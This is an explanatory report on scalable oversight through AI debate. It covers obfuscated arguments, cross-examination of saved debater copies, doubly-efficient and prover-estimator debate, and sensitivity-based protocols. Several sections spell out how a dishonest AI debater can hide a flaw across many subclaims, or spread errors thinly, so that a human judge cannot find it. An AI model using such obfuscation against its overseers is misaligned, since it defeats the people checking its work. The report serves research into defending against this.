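One puzzle was about what happens to the water level when icebergs with different things inside them melt. A debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and an air bubble inside it in one part of the argument, but only the ice in another. The argument depended on both meanings, and the debater could defend whichever meaning suited the claim being challenged. A judge who saw only that claim would not notice the switch. Rejecting every ambiguous argument would not have been a good solution, because honest people write ambiguous sentences too.

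The researchers' solution was a form of cross-examination possible only with AI systems. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, its developers save a copy of the debater. Later in the debate, the opponent can ask the copy whether "the iceberg" included the air. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it answers at random, the opponent can ask several times and show the judge the contradiction. If it always says the air was included, the opponent can attack the claim that fails on that reading. According to *Writeup*, an earlier account of the project, the honest debater could then win by pointing out that the air escapes, whereas the argument required it to sink lower in the water.

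Human debaters can't be copied, so they had to say in advance how they would answer such questions. If an answer came as a surprise, the opponent could return to where the phrase first appeared and replay the debate from there. The researchers also proposed teams of two, in which a partner who had seen only the early part of the debate would answer the questions.

Cross-examination works against debaters who are hiding something they know. It can't reveal the location of a flaw that the debater hasn't found either.

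### Sure that an argument is wrong but unable to say where

Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about whether water would squirt farther from one pipe than from another. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side had an argument from Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. The principle seemed to imply that the pressure was higher in one pipe, which should make its water squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong because it didn't involve friction, but she couldn't find the flaw.

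A judge might still have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler. *Writeup* argues against choosing on that basis, because debate is supposed to spare judges from comparing the overall strength of two long arguments.

Barnes and Christiano worked out a general method for creating this situation deliberately. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, but that has about an even chance of being true even though that answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both claims in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater has either reached a claim that happens to be true or collected enough false assumptions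 to prove almost anything.

Formal logic shows why the flaw is so hard to find. Suppose F is false and the dishonest debater wants to defend it. The debater picks a statement A that has a 50 percent chance of being true and claims:

1. A is true.
2. A implies F.

In logic, "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false. So if F is false, exactly one of the claims "A" and "A implies F" is false. It is the second if A is true and the first otherwise, so someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which.

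The debater can then split each claim again, using two more statements, B and C, that each have a 50 percent chance of being true. To defend A, the debater claims that B implies A (1.1), and that if B implies A, then A is true (1.2). To defend "A implies F," the debater claims that C implies it (2.1), and that if C implies it, then it is true (2.2). There are now four claims, and still exactly one is false:

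| A | B or C | The false claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | 1.1 |
| False | B is false | 1.2 |
| True | C is true | 2.1 |
| True | C is false | 2.2 |

Each of the four cases has a probability of one quarter. If the debater keeps splitting, there are 1,024 claims after ten rounds, and still only one is false. The honest debater can say that each claim has about a 0.1 percent chance of being false, but that doesn't help the judge choose which one to check.

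In this example, A, B and C could be claims about coins that nobody has looked at, and any judge would see that they were irrelevant to the question. So the recipe for real debates calls for subclaims that sound relevant.

A dishonest debater can also spread an error thinly instead of hiding it in one place. *Writeup* considers a counting problem like Alice and Bob's debate about primes, except that both debaters know the true total but can only estimate the count for most smaller ranges. Suppose Alice overstates the total by 1,000. She estimates the count for each half of the range and adds about 500 to each estimate. Both figures are within the margin of error, so Bob can't tell that either is wrong and has to pick a half at random. After 20 halvings there are about a million pieces, with roughly 1,000 errors among them. If Bob guesses every time, his chance of reaching an error is about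 one in 1,000.

### A number that supposedly has no factors

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography, in which the debaters have to say whether RSA-2048 can be factored. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, made by multiplying two large primes that are extremely hard to find. The honest debater runs a standard test, which shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says the number has no prime factors below some value X and none above it.

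At least one of these two claims must be false. But if an honest debater could always identify a false one as the dishonest debater kept splitting the range, the honest debater would soon find a factor. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a version in which the dishonest debater divides the range into many intervals at once and claims that each is empty. At most two of those claims are false, so with a million intervals, a random check has at most a two in a million chance of finding a false one.

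The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest side, by saying that the proof of the test contains an error somewhere but is too long to search. A judge could probably tell the two complaints apart. The proof is fairly short, so a debater who knew that it contained an error should be able to find it, whereas nobody would expect a debater to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, since a judge could learn to refuse arguments of this type. They are more worried about arguments that look more like honest ones, and point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

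### Honest arguments were long too

The simplest refusal rule would reject any argument that is long, has many steps that must all be correct, or is still in dispute when the debate ends. Obfuscated arguments have all three features. Barnes and Christiano checked whether honest arguments do too by writing out the correct arguments for two of their physics puzzles as trees, in which each claim branches into the subclaims that support it.

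With less than half of each tree filled in, there were already around 30 claims. Many of them had to be true for the conclusion to follow, and a mistake in any of those could have undermined the argument. In the tree for a puzzle about three icebergs, only one branch had reached a claim simple enough to judge. Barnes and Christiano expected the honest debater to lose if the judge ruled on one of the other claims, because nobody had thought enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it. The debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, even though their answer was right.

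The judge would also have needed to be extremely sure of simple claims. Where the debaters disagreed most at the bottom of a tree, the honest one put the probability at about 100 percent and the dishonest one at 96 percent, so a judge who was 97 percent sure would have been closer to the dishonest debater. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure to favor the honest one, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

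If an argument needs 60 claims to be true, and the judge is 99 percent sure of each one independently, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99^60, or about 55 percent. Small doubts add up here because every claim is essential. The evidence in *Milward* was different, because each study supported the conclusion separately and a weak one did little damage.

Rejecting every argument that differs from the reasoning that convinced the debater would exclude obfuscated arguments, because the debater knows their conclusions are false, but it would often exclude honest arguments too. A physicist may reach an answer through shortcuts that years of practice have made obvious. A judge without that experience needs either a justification for each shortcut or a much longer argument that avoids them. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90 percent sure of an answer far more often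 than they can write an argument that would make a layperson equally sure.

A rule against complicated arguments would therefore have rejected the honest arguments in these debates along with the dishonest ones. If both sides have long arguments, the rule gives the judge no reason to prefer either.

The evidence that obfuscated arguments would fool people is weaker. Barnes and Christiano built dishonest argument trees for puzzles about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and found no easy way to locate the flaws without checking every claim. But Barnes told Filan that the researchers had mostly "eyeballed" such arguments and had not robustly shown that the strategy works. They had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. It was also less clear that the strategy helped in unstructured debates, because dishonest debaters had many easier tricks. Brown-Cohen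 and colleagues say that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in this work, which describes the pipes debate better than the trees that the researchers built on purpose. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still described the search for a solution as an active area of research.

### "There is an error somewhere"

A judge can't tell a sound argument from an obfuscated one by its appearance or by how the debate ends. In an obfuscated debate, the dishonest debater says the argument is probably sound, and the honest one says it contains an error but can't say where. When the argument is sound, a dishonest opponent can also say it contains an error they can't locate. Checking a single step is unlikely to help, because every step of the sound argument is correct and a step of the obfuscated one almost certainly will be too.

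The judge therefore can't tell which debater is honest from the fact that a dispute is unsettled, whether the rule accepts unsettled arguments or rejects them.

The number of objections is also a poor guide. *Writeup* points out that a dishonest debater with only a 10 percent chance of winning gains from raising any objection that has a better chance of succeeding. The honest debater may then let a bad objection pass, because contesting it could be riskier than conceding it and winning on another point.

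Checking more steps would work if the judge could check nearly all of them. If one of 1,024 claims were flawed, the judge would have to check 973 to have a 95 percent chance of finding the flaw. A judge with that much time would not need a debate, because both sides could write out their whole arguments and a human or an AI checker could read them. When a reader suggested something similar, Barnes agreed that it would work, but only for arguments short enough to write down in full.

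This removes much of the expected benefit of debate. Irving and colleagues had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which let the judge settle any question in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano concluded that without that power, the judge can trust only answers in MA, a class that adds random checks to the written proofs of NP.

They thought judges could still trust a large argument if a random search would be likely to find a flaw. A search is likely to find one if the argument is small enough, or if it would take many flaws to overturn its conclusion. They doubted that arguments of either kind exist for many important decisions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Li and colleagues later developed debate rules that replace the judge's impression of complexity with a precise condition on how sensitive an argument is to errors.

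### Debating whether an argument is suspicious

A reader replying to Barnes and Christiano proposed that when an honest debater suspects obfuscation, the two sides should instead debate whether the argument is obfuscated. The honest debater would then not have to find the flaw, but only show that neither side could be expected to find one in that kind of argument. Barnes called this the obvious next step.

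Refusing credit to claims that cannot be checked could work when a debater claims that a number has no factors, because the honest debater can explain why factoring is hard. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests a test that would not require an explanation. The honest debater secretly multiplies two primes and gives the result to a fresh copy of the opponent. If the copy also claims that this number has no factors in any interval, the honest debater reveals the primes. This resembles the tests that PCAST wanted for forensic examiners.

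But the copy could answer that it doesn't know. To count that answer against the copy, the judge would have to be sure that the planted problem was as hard as the original, and nobody had a useful general way to establish that. For some problems, inventing an example with a known solution is as hard as solving one set by someone else, so the honest debater has nothing to plant.

In physics, an expert's suspicion of an argument may rest on experience. Barnes imagined a debater who has solved many problems and feels that one approach will get messy while another is cleaner. In the interview with Filan, she said that an argument about mechanics might seem fishy to her because arguments from energy are usually simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. A judge is in that position on almost every subject, so an obfuscated argument can succeed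 even if every expert finds it suspicious, as long as none of them can explain why.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* describes a version of debate that assumes this won't happen, because every bad argument has an explanation of why it is bad. That may be true of the pipes, since the argument from Bernoulli's principle must go wrong at some step. But the explanation helps the judge only if the honest debater can find it and the judge can follow it.

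AI systems may have the same trouble as human experts. Much of what they know consists of patterns that held across their training data. A debater could in principle defend such a pattern by stating how well it worked on each half of the data, then splitting whichever half the opponent disputed. But it would have to remember how the pattern had performed on every example, which Barnes thought unreasonable to expect. This kind of knowledge remains a problem even for the newer debate rules.

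The judge cannot rely on the honest debater's word that an argument feels wrong, because the dishonest debater can claim the same about the honest argument.

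## Debate rules under which the arguer loses if nobody can settle the claim

A judge can decide in advance which debater loses if a dispute stays unsettled. Two debate protocols (sets of rules for a debate) place the burden of proof on the arguer, the debater who makes the argument. Doubly-efficient debate requires the arguer to write out every step, so that an honest opponent can read through them and find any flaw. Prover-estimator debate lets the opponent express doubt without locating a flaw, and the arguer must then show that the doubt is misplaced.

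### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, consider an AI system that drafts laws and contracts. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage matters. But paying lawyers to read a whole contract would be far too expensive if it produced only one training example. In their protocol, Alice defends an answer and Bob attacks it:

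1. Alice writes out her complete argument, in steps small enough for a person to judge.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge looks only at that step and whatever it directly depends on. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

In the earlier example of a large software change, the coding AI would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Obfuscated arguments fail under this rule because Bob can predict what a person would think of each step and go through the steps until he finds the bad one. A debater who claims that RSA-2048 has no factors would have to write out a check of all the possible factors, of which there are more than 10^300.

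Suppose the full argument takes T steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the honest debater can win in time proportional to T log T, only slightly more than it takes to work out the answer, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however large T is.

People often disagree about a single step, so in a second version of the protocol, Alice predicts how they would split. Suppose she is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn and leaves out a study because she predicts that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people whether they see one, and Alice wins if the share who do is close enough to three quarters.

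This version works only if small errors in these predictions can't add up to a different conclusion. If 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, one wrong answer hardly changes the percentage who said yes, but it does change whether the number who said yes is odd or even. The number K measures this sensitivity. An error in the predicted answers can change the probability of the conclusion by at most K times the size of the error. The honest debater then wins at least 60 percent of the time, and the judge can repeat the debate to become more certain. The number of human answers needed grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. Even with K = 1, the protocol in the paper has the judge collect roughly 20 million answers about the disputed step, which is far too many to be practical.

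Human judges take part only during training. Once the system is in use, people trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

### Why writing everything out can cost too much

The guarantee is of little use if T is enormous. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may reach an answer in a few steps that rely on patterns it learned in training, while a version of the reasoning that people could check might be about as long as the training data.

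Suppose Alice can solve a problem in 1,000 steps, but a person would need 1,000 smaller steps to check each one. Alice would have to write out a million steps. If she could instead write her 1,000 steps and expand only the one Bob chooses, she would write 2,000. More layers would reduce the number further relative to the full argument. But Bob would have to know which step to choose, so Alice could again use an obfuscated argument.

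### Making the arguer dispute the doubts

Prover-estimator debate keeps the savings from decomposition. Alice, the *prover*, splits claims into subclaims, and Bob, the *estimator*, only says how likely they are to be true. At the start, Alice gives her answer and Bob gives a probability that the original claim is true. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
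2. She splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
4. A program works out what these estimates imply about the current claim and compares the result with Bob's earlier probability. Alice gains if the earlier figure was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim whose probability she disputes, and it becomes the current claim.

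A human judge rules only at the end, on whether the last remaining claim is true.

Earlier debate rules required Bob to find the flaw in Alice's argument, but prover-estimator debate requires Alice to find the flaw in Bob's doubts, so Bob wins if neither can locate an error. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who puts all the code for a task into one giant function, which probably contains bugs that neither the programmer nor a reviewer could locate. Bob can give low probabilities to the claims that the code works, and Alice can't reliably say which probability is too low. If the code does work, Alice can win by offering enough tests to show that it probably works even if Bob doubts any one of them.

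### Ten subclaims and one hidden error

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither Alice nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. Bob gives each a 10 percent chance of being false.

Alice picks a subclaim and says that Bob's probability of 0.9 is too low. If the judge ruled on it immediately, nine times out of ten she would be right and gain 0.1, the difference between 0.9 and 1. One time in ten she would have picked the false subclaim and would lose 0.9. Her average gain would be 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

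Alice could instead split the chosen subclaim into ten more, again hiding any error so that neither debater can find it. Each new piece has a 1 percent chance of being false, so Bob gives it a 0.99 probability of being true. Alice then gains 0.01 99 times out of 100 and loses 0.99 the other time, so her average gain is still zero. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to choose one of the hundred pieces to attack and would have lost the debate 99 times out of 100.

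Bob also has to say how the subclaims are related. If ten subclaims were independent and each had a 90 percent chance of being true, all ten would have a 35 percent chance of being true together, which would contradict his view that the main claim is false. He avoids this by saying that exactly one of the ten is false.

### How the rewards work

The size of the rewards depends on ρ, which measures how stable Alice's arguments have to be. If Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by at most ε, the probability of the claim they support can be off by at most ρ times ε.

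Number the rounds from d down to 0, with the human ruling in round 0. In round k, Alice receives

s × (v − p) / ρ^k.

Here p is Bob's earlier probability for the current claim, and s is 1 if Alice called p too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she accepted it. The value v is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if false. In round 0, the judge decides whether the claim is true. In earlier rounds, the program draws a set of answers to the subclaims at random, using Bob's probabilities, and checks whether they make the claim true. Alice also receives 1/ρ^(d+1) at the start if her answer matches one drawn at random using Bob's first probability. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

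Bob can't gain by lying early and correcting himself later, because the rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round. For example, if ρ = 2 and d = 2, the starting reward is 1/8 and the maximum rewards for the rounds are 1/4, 1/2 and 1. Alice defends a true claim, and Bob gives it a probability of only 0.2. She says this is too low and splits the claim into true subclaims.

- If Bob is honest about the subclaims, they imply that the claim is true. Alice gains 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.2.
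- If Bob wants to stay consistent with his first estimate, he must be off by at least 0.4 on some subclaim, because the argument is stable. Alice picks that one. If he is honest in the next round, she gains at least 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.2.
- If he keeps lying, he must be off by at least 0.2 on one of the next subclaims. The judge then rules that it is true, and Alice gains at least 0.2.

Alice therefore gains at least 0.2 wherever Bob's lie ends. The lie lowered her starting reward by only 0.1 on average (0.8 × 1/8), so Bob would have done better to tell the truth.

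### What the theorem guarantees

Let q be the number of subclaims in each split, n the length of the question, V Alice's total reward and η a small margin of error. In the corrected version of July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two results:

- **Completeness.** Suppose that Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and that her decomposition is stable, and that each of these conditions fails on at most a share γ of questions. Then on at least 1 − 2γ of questions, an honest Alice can earn an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
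- **Soundness.** For every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who can limit her average reward over all questions to P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η. Bob's program needs at most on the order of q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η² steps, and may consult Alice's strategy at each step.

With ρ = 2 and d = 2, an honest Alice scores at least 0.125. If she answers 40 percent of questions wrong, Bob can limit her score to 0.075 plus η, so she has a reason to become more accurate. The theorem also implies that if each of the two completeness conditions fails on at most 1 percent of questions, training that gets close enough to equilibrium produces an Alice who answers less than 5 percent of questions wrong.

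The computation Bob needs grows quickly with the number of subclaims. The factor q × 2^(3q) is 128 for two subclaims and more than 10 billion for ten, because Bob has to keep track of every combination of true and false answers. The margin η also has to be much smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1), or it would obscure the difference between honest and dishonest play. Bob therefore needs more computation when debates are deeper or arguments are less stable.

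To prove soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a Bob who considers every combination of answers equally likely. If Alice can tell his probabilities from the truth by more than a small margin, they adjust the probabilities to reduce her advantage, then repeat. This takes a limited number of adjustments, so a program of limited size can produce probabilities in which Alice finds no reliable mistake. Each adjustment requires knowing the true answers, so nobody could carry out this procedure. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but developers would have to find one by training.

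### Why the protocol rejects some true claims

The soundness result doesn't require Alice's argument to be stable. A dishonest Alice can split a claim however she likes, even into subclaims that nobody can answer, and Bob can still limit her reward. The completeness result does require stability, so an honest Alice who has only an unstable argument may lose.

Suppose the claim in the ten-subclaim example is true, and so are all ten subclaims and the ten parts of each one. Bob can give the same probabilities as before, claiming that one subclaim is false but that he doesn't know which. His estimates are consistent in every round, so Alice earns nothing until the judge rules that the last piece is true, when she gains 0.01. With the reward scale for ρ = 2, a stable argument would have earned her at least 0.125. A dishonest Alice with a false claim would average zero, so an honest Alice does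 only slightly better.

Developers could set ρ to 10, which is high enough to cover this argument. But the guaranteed reward would then fall to 1/1,000 and shrink by another factor of ten with each further level. Detecting the difference during training would take about as many debates as if Bob picked pieces at random.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these false rejections because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when both rest on unstable arguments. But an honest Alice needs to find only one stable argument, and training rewards her for using it.

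In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's account, Barnes said she had always considered obfuscation a problem of completeness. A judge could already get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then ignore honest arguments too. Prover-estimator debate makes some progress on completeness, since an honest prover with a stable argument is sure of a reward and nobody has to decide whether the argument looks suspicious. But Barnes didn't think the protocol solved the examples from her original work, and its theorem doesn't show how many important questions have stable arguments.

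### The mistake in the first version

The 2025 version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability using *conditional* probabilities, the probability of each subclaim given the answers to the ones before it. The corrected definition uses *marginal* probabilities, the probability of each subclaim by itself. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error, and joined as coauthors on the corrected version.

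The difference matters when doubts are related. Suppose ten witnesses all tell the truth, and Alice's claim follows if most of them do. Bob says there is a 10 percent chance that all ten are lying together. His marginal probability for each witness is off by only 0.1. But his estimates also imply that the second witness is certainly lying if the first is, and this conditional probability is off by 1.

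The original definition covered only small changes in conditional probabilities, so it left out this kind of doubt. Under that definition, a majority of ten witnesses could look so stable that small errors in the subclaims would almost cancel out. But the errors may not cancel, because Bob's story about a conspiracy leaves 10 percent doubt about the conclusion. The corrected definition covers such stories and lets errors grow by at most a factor of ρ from one level to the next. The correction also raised the bound on Bob's compute from a factor of 2^(2q) to 2^(3q), which is about a thousand times as much for ten subclaims.

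### What the guarantee assumes about Bob and the judge

Soundness holds only on average, so a wrong answer may still earn a reward in a particular debate. Li and colleagues note that Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times during training for each update to Alice, so that he can respond to her latest strategy. In Guan and Hou's experiments (*When Debate Fails*, 2026), models trained under rules of this kind settled into degenerate strategies instead.

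Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. One reader asked Irving what would happen if only Alice knew where the flaw was. In the ten-subclaim example, she would always pick a true subclaim and gain 0.1. Irving replied that the theorem assumes both debaters can draw on the same knowledge, as copies of one model could. If Alice were a much stronger model, he would expect her to find arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

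Another reader worried about judges with a consistent bias, such as tending to think gloomy claims improbable. Alice could choose subclaims that exploit this bias, forcing Bob to contradict either the judge or his own earlier estimates. Irving agreed this was a serious problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) similarly points out that the guarantees for doubly-efficient debate treat human judgments as defining the correct answer, whereas a person using an AI system may make a mistake when checking it.

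### Proofs from a single AI system

A judge may not need Bob. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two AI systems of equal ability, at least one of which must argue for the truth. They instead use *interactive proofs*, in which a single untrusted system must convince a much weaker judge by answering unpredictable questions.

Their method works when a conclusion is *robust*, meaning that it would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgments behind it were different. Suppose an AI system reviews a set of records, and its conclusion depends on a million judgments about individual passages. The conclusion would survive errors in up to 1 percent of them. In the cheapest version for such conclusions:

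1. The AI system predicts all one million human judgments and sends the judge a short cryptographic code computed from the full list. It can't feasibly change the list later without the judge noticing.
2. It proves, by standard cryptographic methods, that the judgments on the list lead to its conclusion.
3. The judge picks 200 entries at random and asks people whether the predictions are right. The judge rejects the conclusion if any of them is wrong.

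If the conclusion is false, more than 1 percent of the entries must be wrong, because fewer errors couldn't have changed the result. The chance that all 200 checks miss them is at most 0.99^200, or about 13 percent, and repeating the process lowers it further. The number of checks needed depends on how robust the conclusion is, not on how many judgments it uses.

Again, the AI system has the burden of proof and some true claims can't meet it. If a single wrong entry among the million could make a conclusion false, 200 random checks would almost certainly miss that entry. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no method of this kind works for all computations. They suggest that developers could make many tasks more robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. They also give a method that requires only one check when human judgments, or the contents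 of a database, follow a simple enough mathematical pattern.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) made the approach more efficient by returning the AI system to a saved state, so that it answers each question without knowing what else the judge has asked, as in Barnes and Christiano's cross-examination. Rewinding replaces the cryptography, but it fails if the system can keep notes somewhere the judge doesn't reset.

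A simple image classifier replaced the human judge in tests of the method. For computations that used up to 67 million of the classifier's judgments, the verifying program typically had to check only about 76. Excluding a one-time setup, verification became faster than repeating the whole computation at about seven million judgments, and it took an eighth of the time for the largest computation.

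In this approach, the judge needs a full description of the computation, even if the judge doesn't have time to carry it out. Chen and colleagues leave open how to verify an AI system's work on a task that people don't know how to do.

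## A debate rule that rejects arguments a few errors could overturn

Li and colleagues designed a debate protocol to address the main weakness of spot checks, which rarely catch a false conclusion that depends on a single error. Alice, who makes the argument, loses at once if a few errors could overturn her conclusion. If her argument passes this test but her conclusion is false, it must rest on enough errors that her opponent, Bob, has a fair chance of finding one at random.

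The rule refuses credit to any argument that fails the sensitivity test, even if its conclusion is true. Anyone who knows how the subclaims combine can calculate whether an argument passes, whereas a rule against complicated arguments would depend on the judge's impression.

### How a debate proceeds

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a simple rule for combining subclaims, such as a majority vote, and on a sensitivity limit ρ. Alice answers the original question. Each round then goes as follows:

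1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. She loses if her answers don't imply what she said about the current claim.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. Alice loses if the result is above ρ.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation, and it becomes the current claim.

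After the last round, a person judges the one claim that remains. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer to it.

Suppose Alice has done a social science project and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees to accept her claim if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are sound and support the assumption. Each subclaim is that a particular paper is sound and supports the assumption.

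Now suppose only 49 papers qualify, so Alice's claim is false. To defend it, she has to say that at least 50 do. If she says 50, she needs only one lie, but a single error would overturn her conclusion, so she fails the sensitivity test. If she says 66, she can pass the test, but at least 17 of those answers are lies, and Bob has at least a 26 percent chance of picking one.

Here Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims. He doesn't need to know which papers are unsound, so Alice can't defeat him just by choosing subclaims he can't answer. In the debate about prime numbers, he had to know the true counts.

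Bob can't use the sensitivity test to check whether Alice listed the right 99 papers. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify whether a split is valid, and a debater whose split fails this check loses immediately. The check is a second refusal rule, because it may reject some valid splits that are hard to verify.

### Measuring sensitivity

The limit ρ is the stability measure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use in prover-estimator debate. If each of Alice's answers is wrong with probability at most ε, her conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are related.

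For example, Bob might say that 17 of Alice's 66 supporting papers are unsound, and that any 17 are as likely as any others. This casts only 26 percent doubt on each paper but makes the conclusion certainly wrong, so ρ must be at least 1/0.26, or about 3.9. If Alice relies on 50 papers, Bob can say that one of them is unsound. That casts only 2 percent doubt on each paper and again makes the conclusion certainly wrong, so ρ must be at least 50.

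To find ρ exactly, Bob can use *fractional block sensitivity*, a measure computer scientists developed to study how many pieces of an input a program has to read. A set of answers is an *overturning set* if changing all of them would reverse the conclusion. Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, describe the ordinary version of the measure as the largest number of overturning sets that don't overlap. For example, 66 papers can hold three separate sets of 17, with 15 papers left over.

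The fractional version allows overlaps by giving each overturning set a weight, which makes it a *linear program*, a problem of maximizing or minimizing a sum under simple constraints. If w(B) is the weight of set B, the program is:

- Maximize the sum of all the weights w(B).
- No weight may be negative.
- For each answer, the weights of the sets that contain it may add up to at most 1.

Every such program has a *dual*, a matching problem with the same solution. Here the dual puts weights on the answers instead of the sets. If t(i) is the weight of answer i, the dual is:

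- Minimize the sum of all the weights t(i).
- No weight may be negative.
- In each overturning set, the weights of the answers must add up to at least 1.

Alice has 66 supporting papers, and we can give every set of 17 of them the same weight, for a total of 66/17. Each paper belongs to 17/66 of these sets, so the sets that contain it have a combined weight of exactly 1. The maximum is therefore at least 66/17. For the dual, we give each supporting paper a weight of 1/17 and every other paper a weight of 0. Any overturning set must include at least 17 supporting papers, so it weighs at least 1. The total is again 66/17, so the answer to both problems is about 3.88.

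This number is also the argument's stability. If Bob picks one overturning set with probability proportional to its weight and says the answers in it are wrong, then by his account the conclusion is certainly wrong, and he casts as little doubt as possible on the individual answers.

The two programs also help settle disputes over whether an argument is too sensitive. Bob can prove that it is by showing weights on overturning sets that add up to more than ρ. Alice can prove that it isn't by showing weights on answers that satisfy the dual and add up to ρ or less. Bob therefore can't win merely by alleging that her argument is too sensitive. But q subclaims can have up to 2^q overturning sets, so the calculation is practical only if q is small or the combining rule is as simple as a majority vote.

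The table shows how sensitivity changes with the support that Alice reports.

| What Alice says | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Bob's minimum chance of picking an error if her conclusion is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 papers support a claim that needs a majority | 50 | 1.98 | 51% |
| 66 of 99 do | 17 | 3.88 | 26% |
| 55 of 99 do | 6 | 9.17 | 11% |
| 50 of 99 do | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All 99 subclaims are true, and the claim needs every one | 1 | 99 | 1% |

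The last row is a logical AND. Any single error overturns the conclusion, so each answer is an overturning set by itself and gets a weight of 1. An AND of q true subclaims therefore has ρ = q.

Denying an AND is much easier than defending one. If Alice says that the claim fails because subclaim 12 is false, and that the other 98 are true, only changing her answer about subclaim 12 would reverse her conclusion. So ρ = 1, and Bob always checks that answer. Someone who names a specific mistake in a long chain of reasoning can therefore pass the strictest possible limit, which someone defending the chain may fail.

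The test also doesn't penalize length itself. A survey of 10,000 papers in which two thirds support the claim has a ρ of about 4. A proof with six essential steps has a ρ of 6, so a limit of 5 would accept the survey and reject the proof.

### One essential premise

Many arguments combine evidence that can tolerate a few errors with a step that must be correct. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* predicts that most real computations will contain at least one such step. For example, someone might restate a problem before gathering evidence about it, and a mistake in the restatement could invalidate everything that follows.

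Suppose Alice's claim requires both a majority of the 99 papers and a genuine data set. An error about the data set would overturn her conclusion by itself, so Bob gives that answer a weight of 1. Each of her 66 supporting papers still gets 1/17. The weights total about 4.88, so he checks the data set about 20 percent of the time and otherwise checks a supporting paper chosen at random.

Checking all 100 subclaims equally often would catch a fake data set only 1 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues check human judgments that way in their single-system proofs, so their guarantee wouldn't cover this argument. Li and colleagues can accept it because Bob's probabilities follow the argument's structure. Each further essential premise adds 1 to ρ, so an argument can have a few of them but not dozens.

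Alice also splits only the claims that Bob picks, whereas under Chen and colleagues' method she would have to lay out the whole argument in advance.

### How many checks it takes

To see why Bob's method works, suppose that Alice's current claim is false but her answers imply it. Some of her answers must then be wrong, and correcting all the wrong ones would reverse the conclusion. They are therefore an overturning set, so their weights add up to at least 1. The weights of all her answers add up to at most ρ, or she would have failed the test. Since Bob picks each answer with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a wrong one.

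If he does, Alice has to defend another false claim in the next round, and the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, the chance that she has lost, either during those rounds or because the judge rejects her last claim, is at least 1/ρ^d.

With ρ = 4 and two rounds, this is 1 in 16, so a single debate would often miss a false claim. But an honest Alice never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her answer if she loses even once. Forty-seven debates catch a false claim at least 95 percent of the time and require a person to judge at most 47 final claims. If each claim has 99 subclaims, the full argument has 9,801 final claims. With five rounds, the judge would need about 3,070 debates, and the full argument would have about 9.5 billion final claims.

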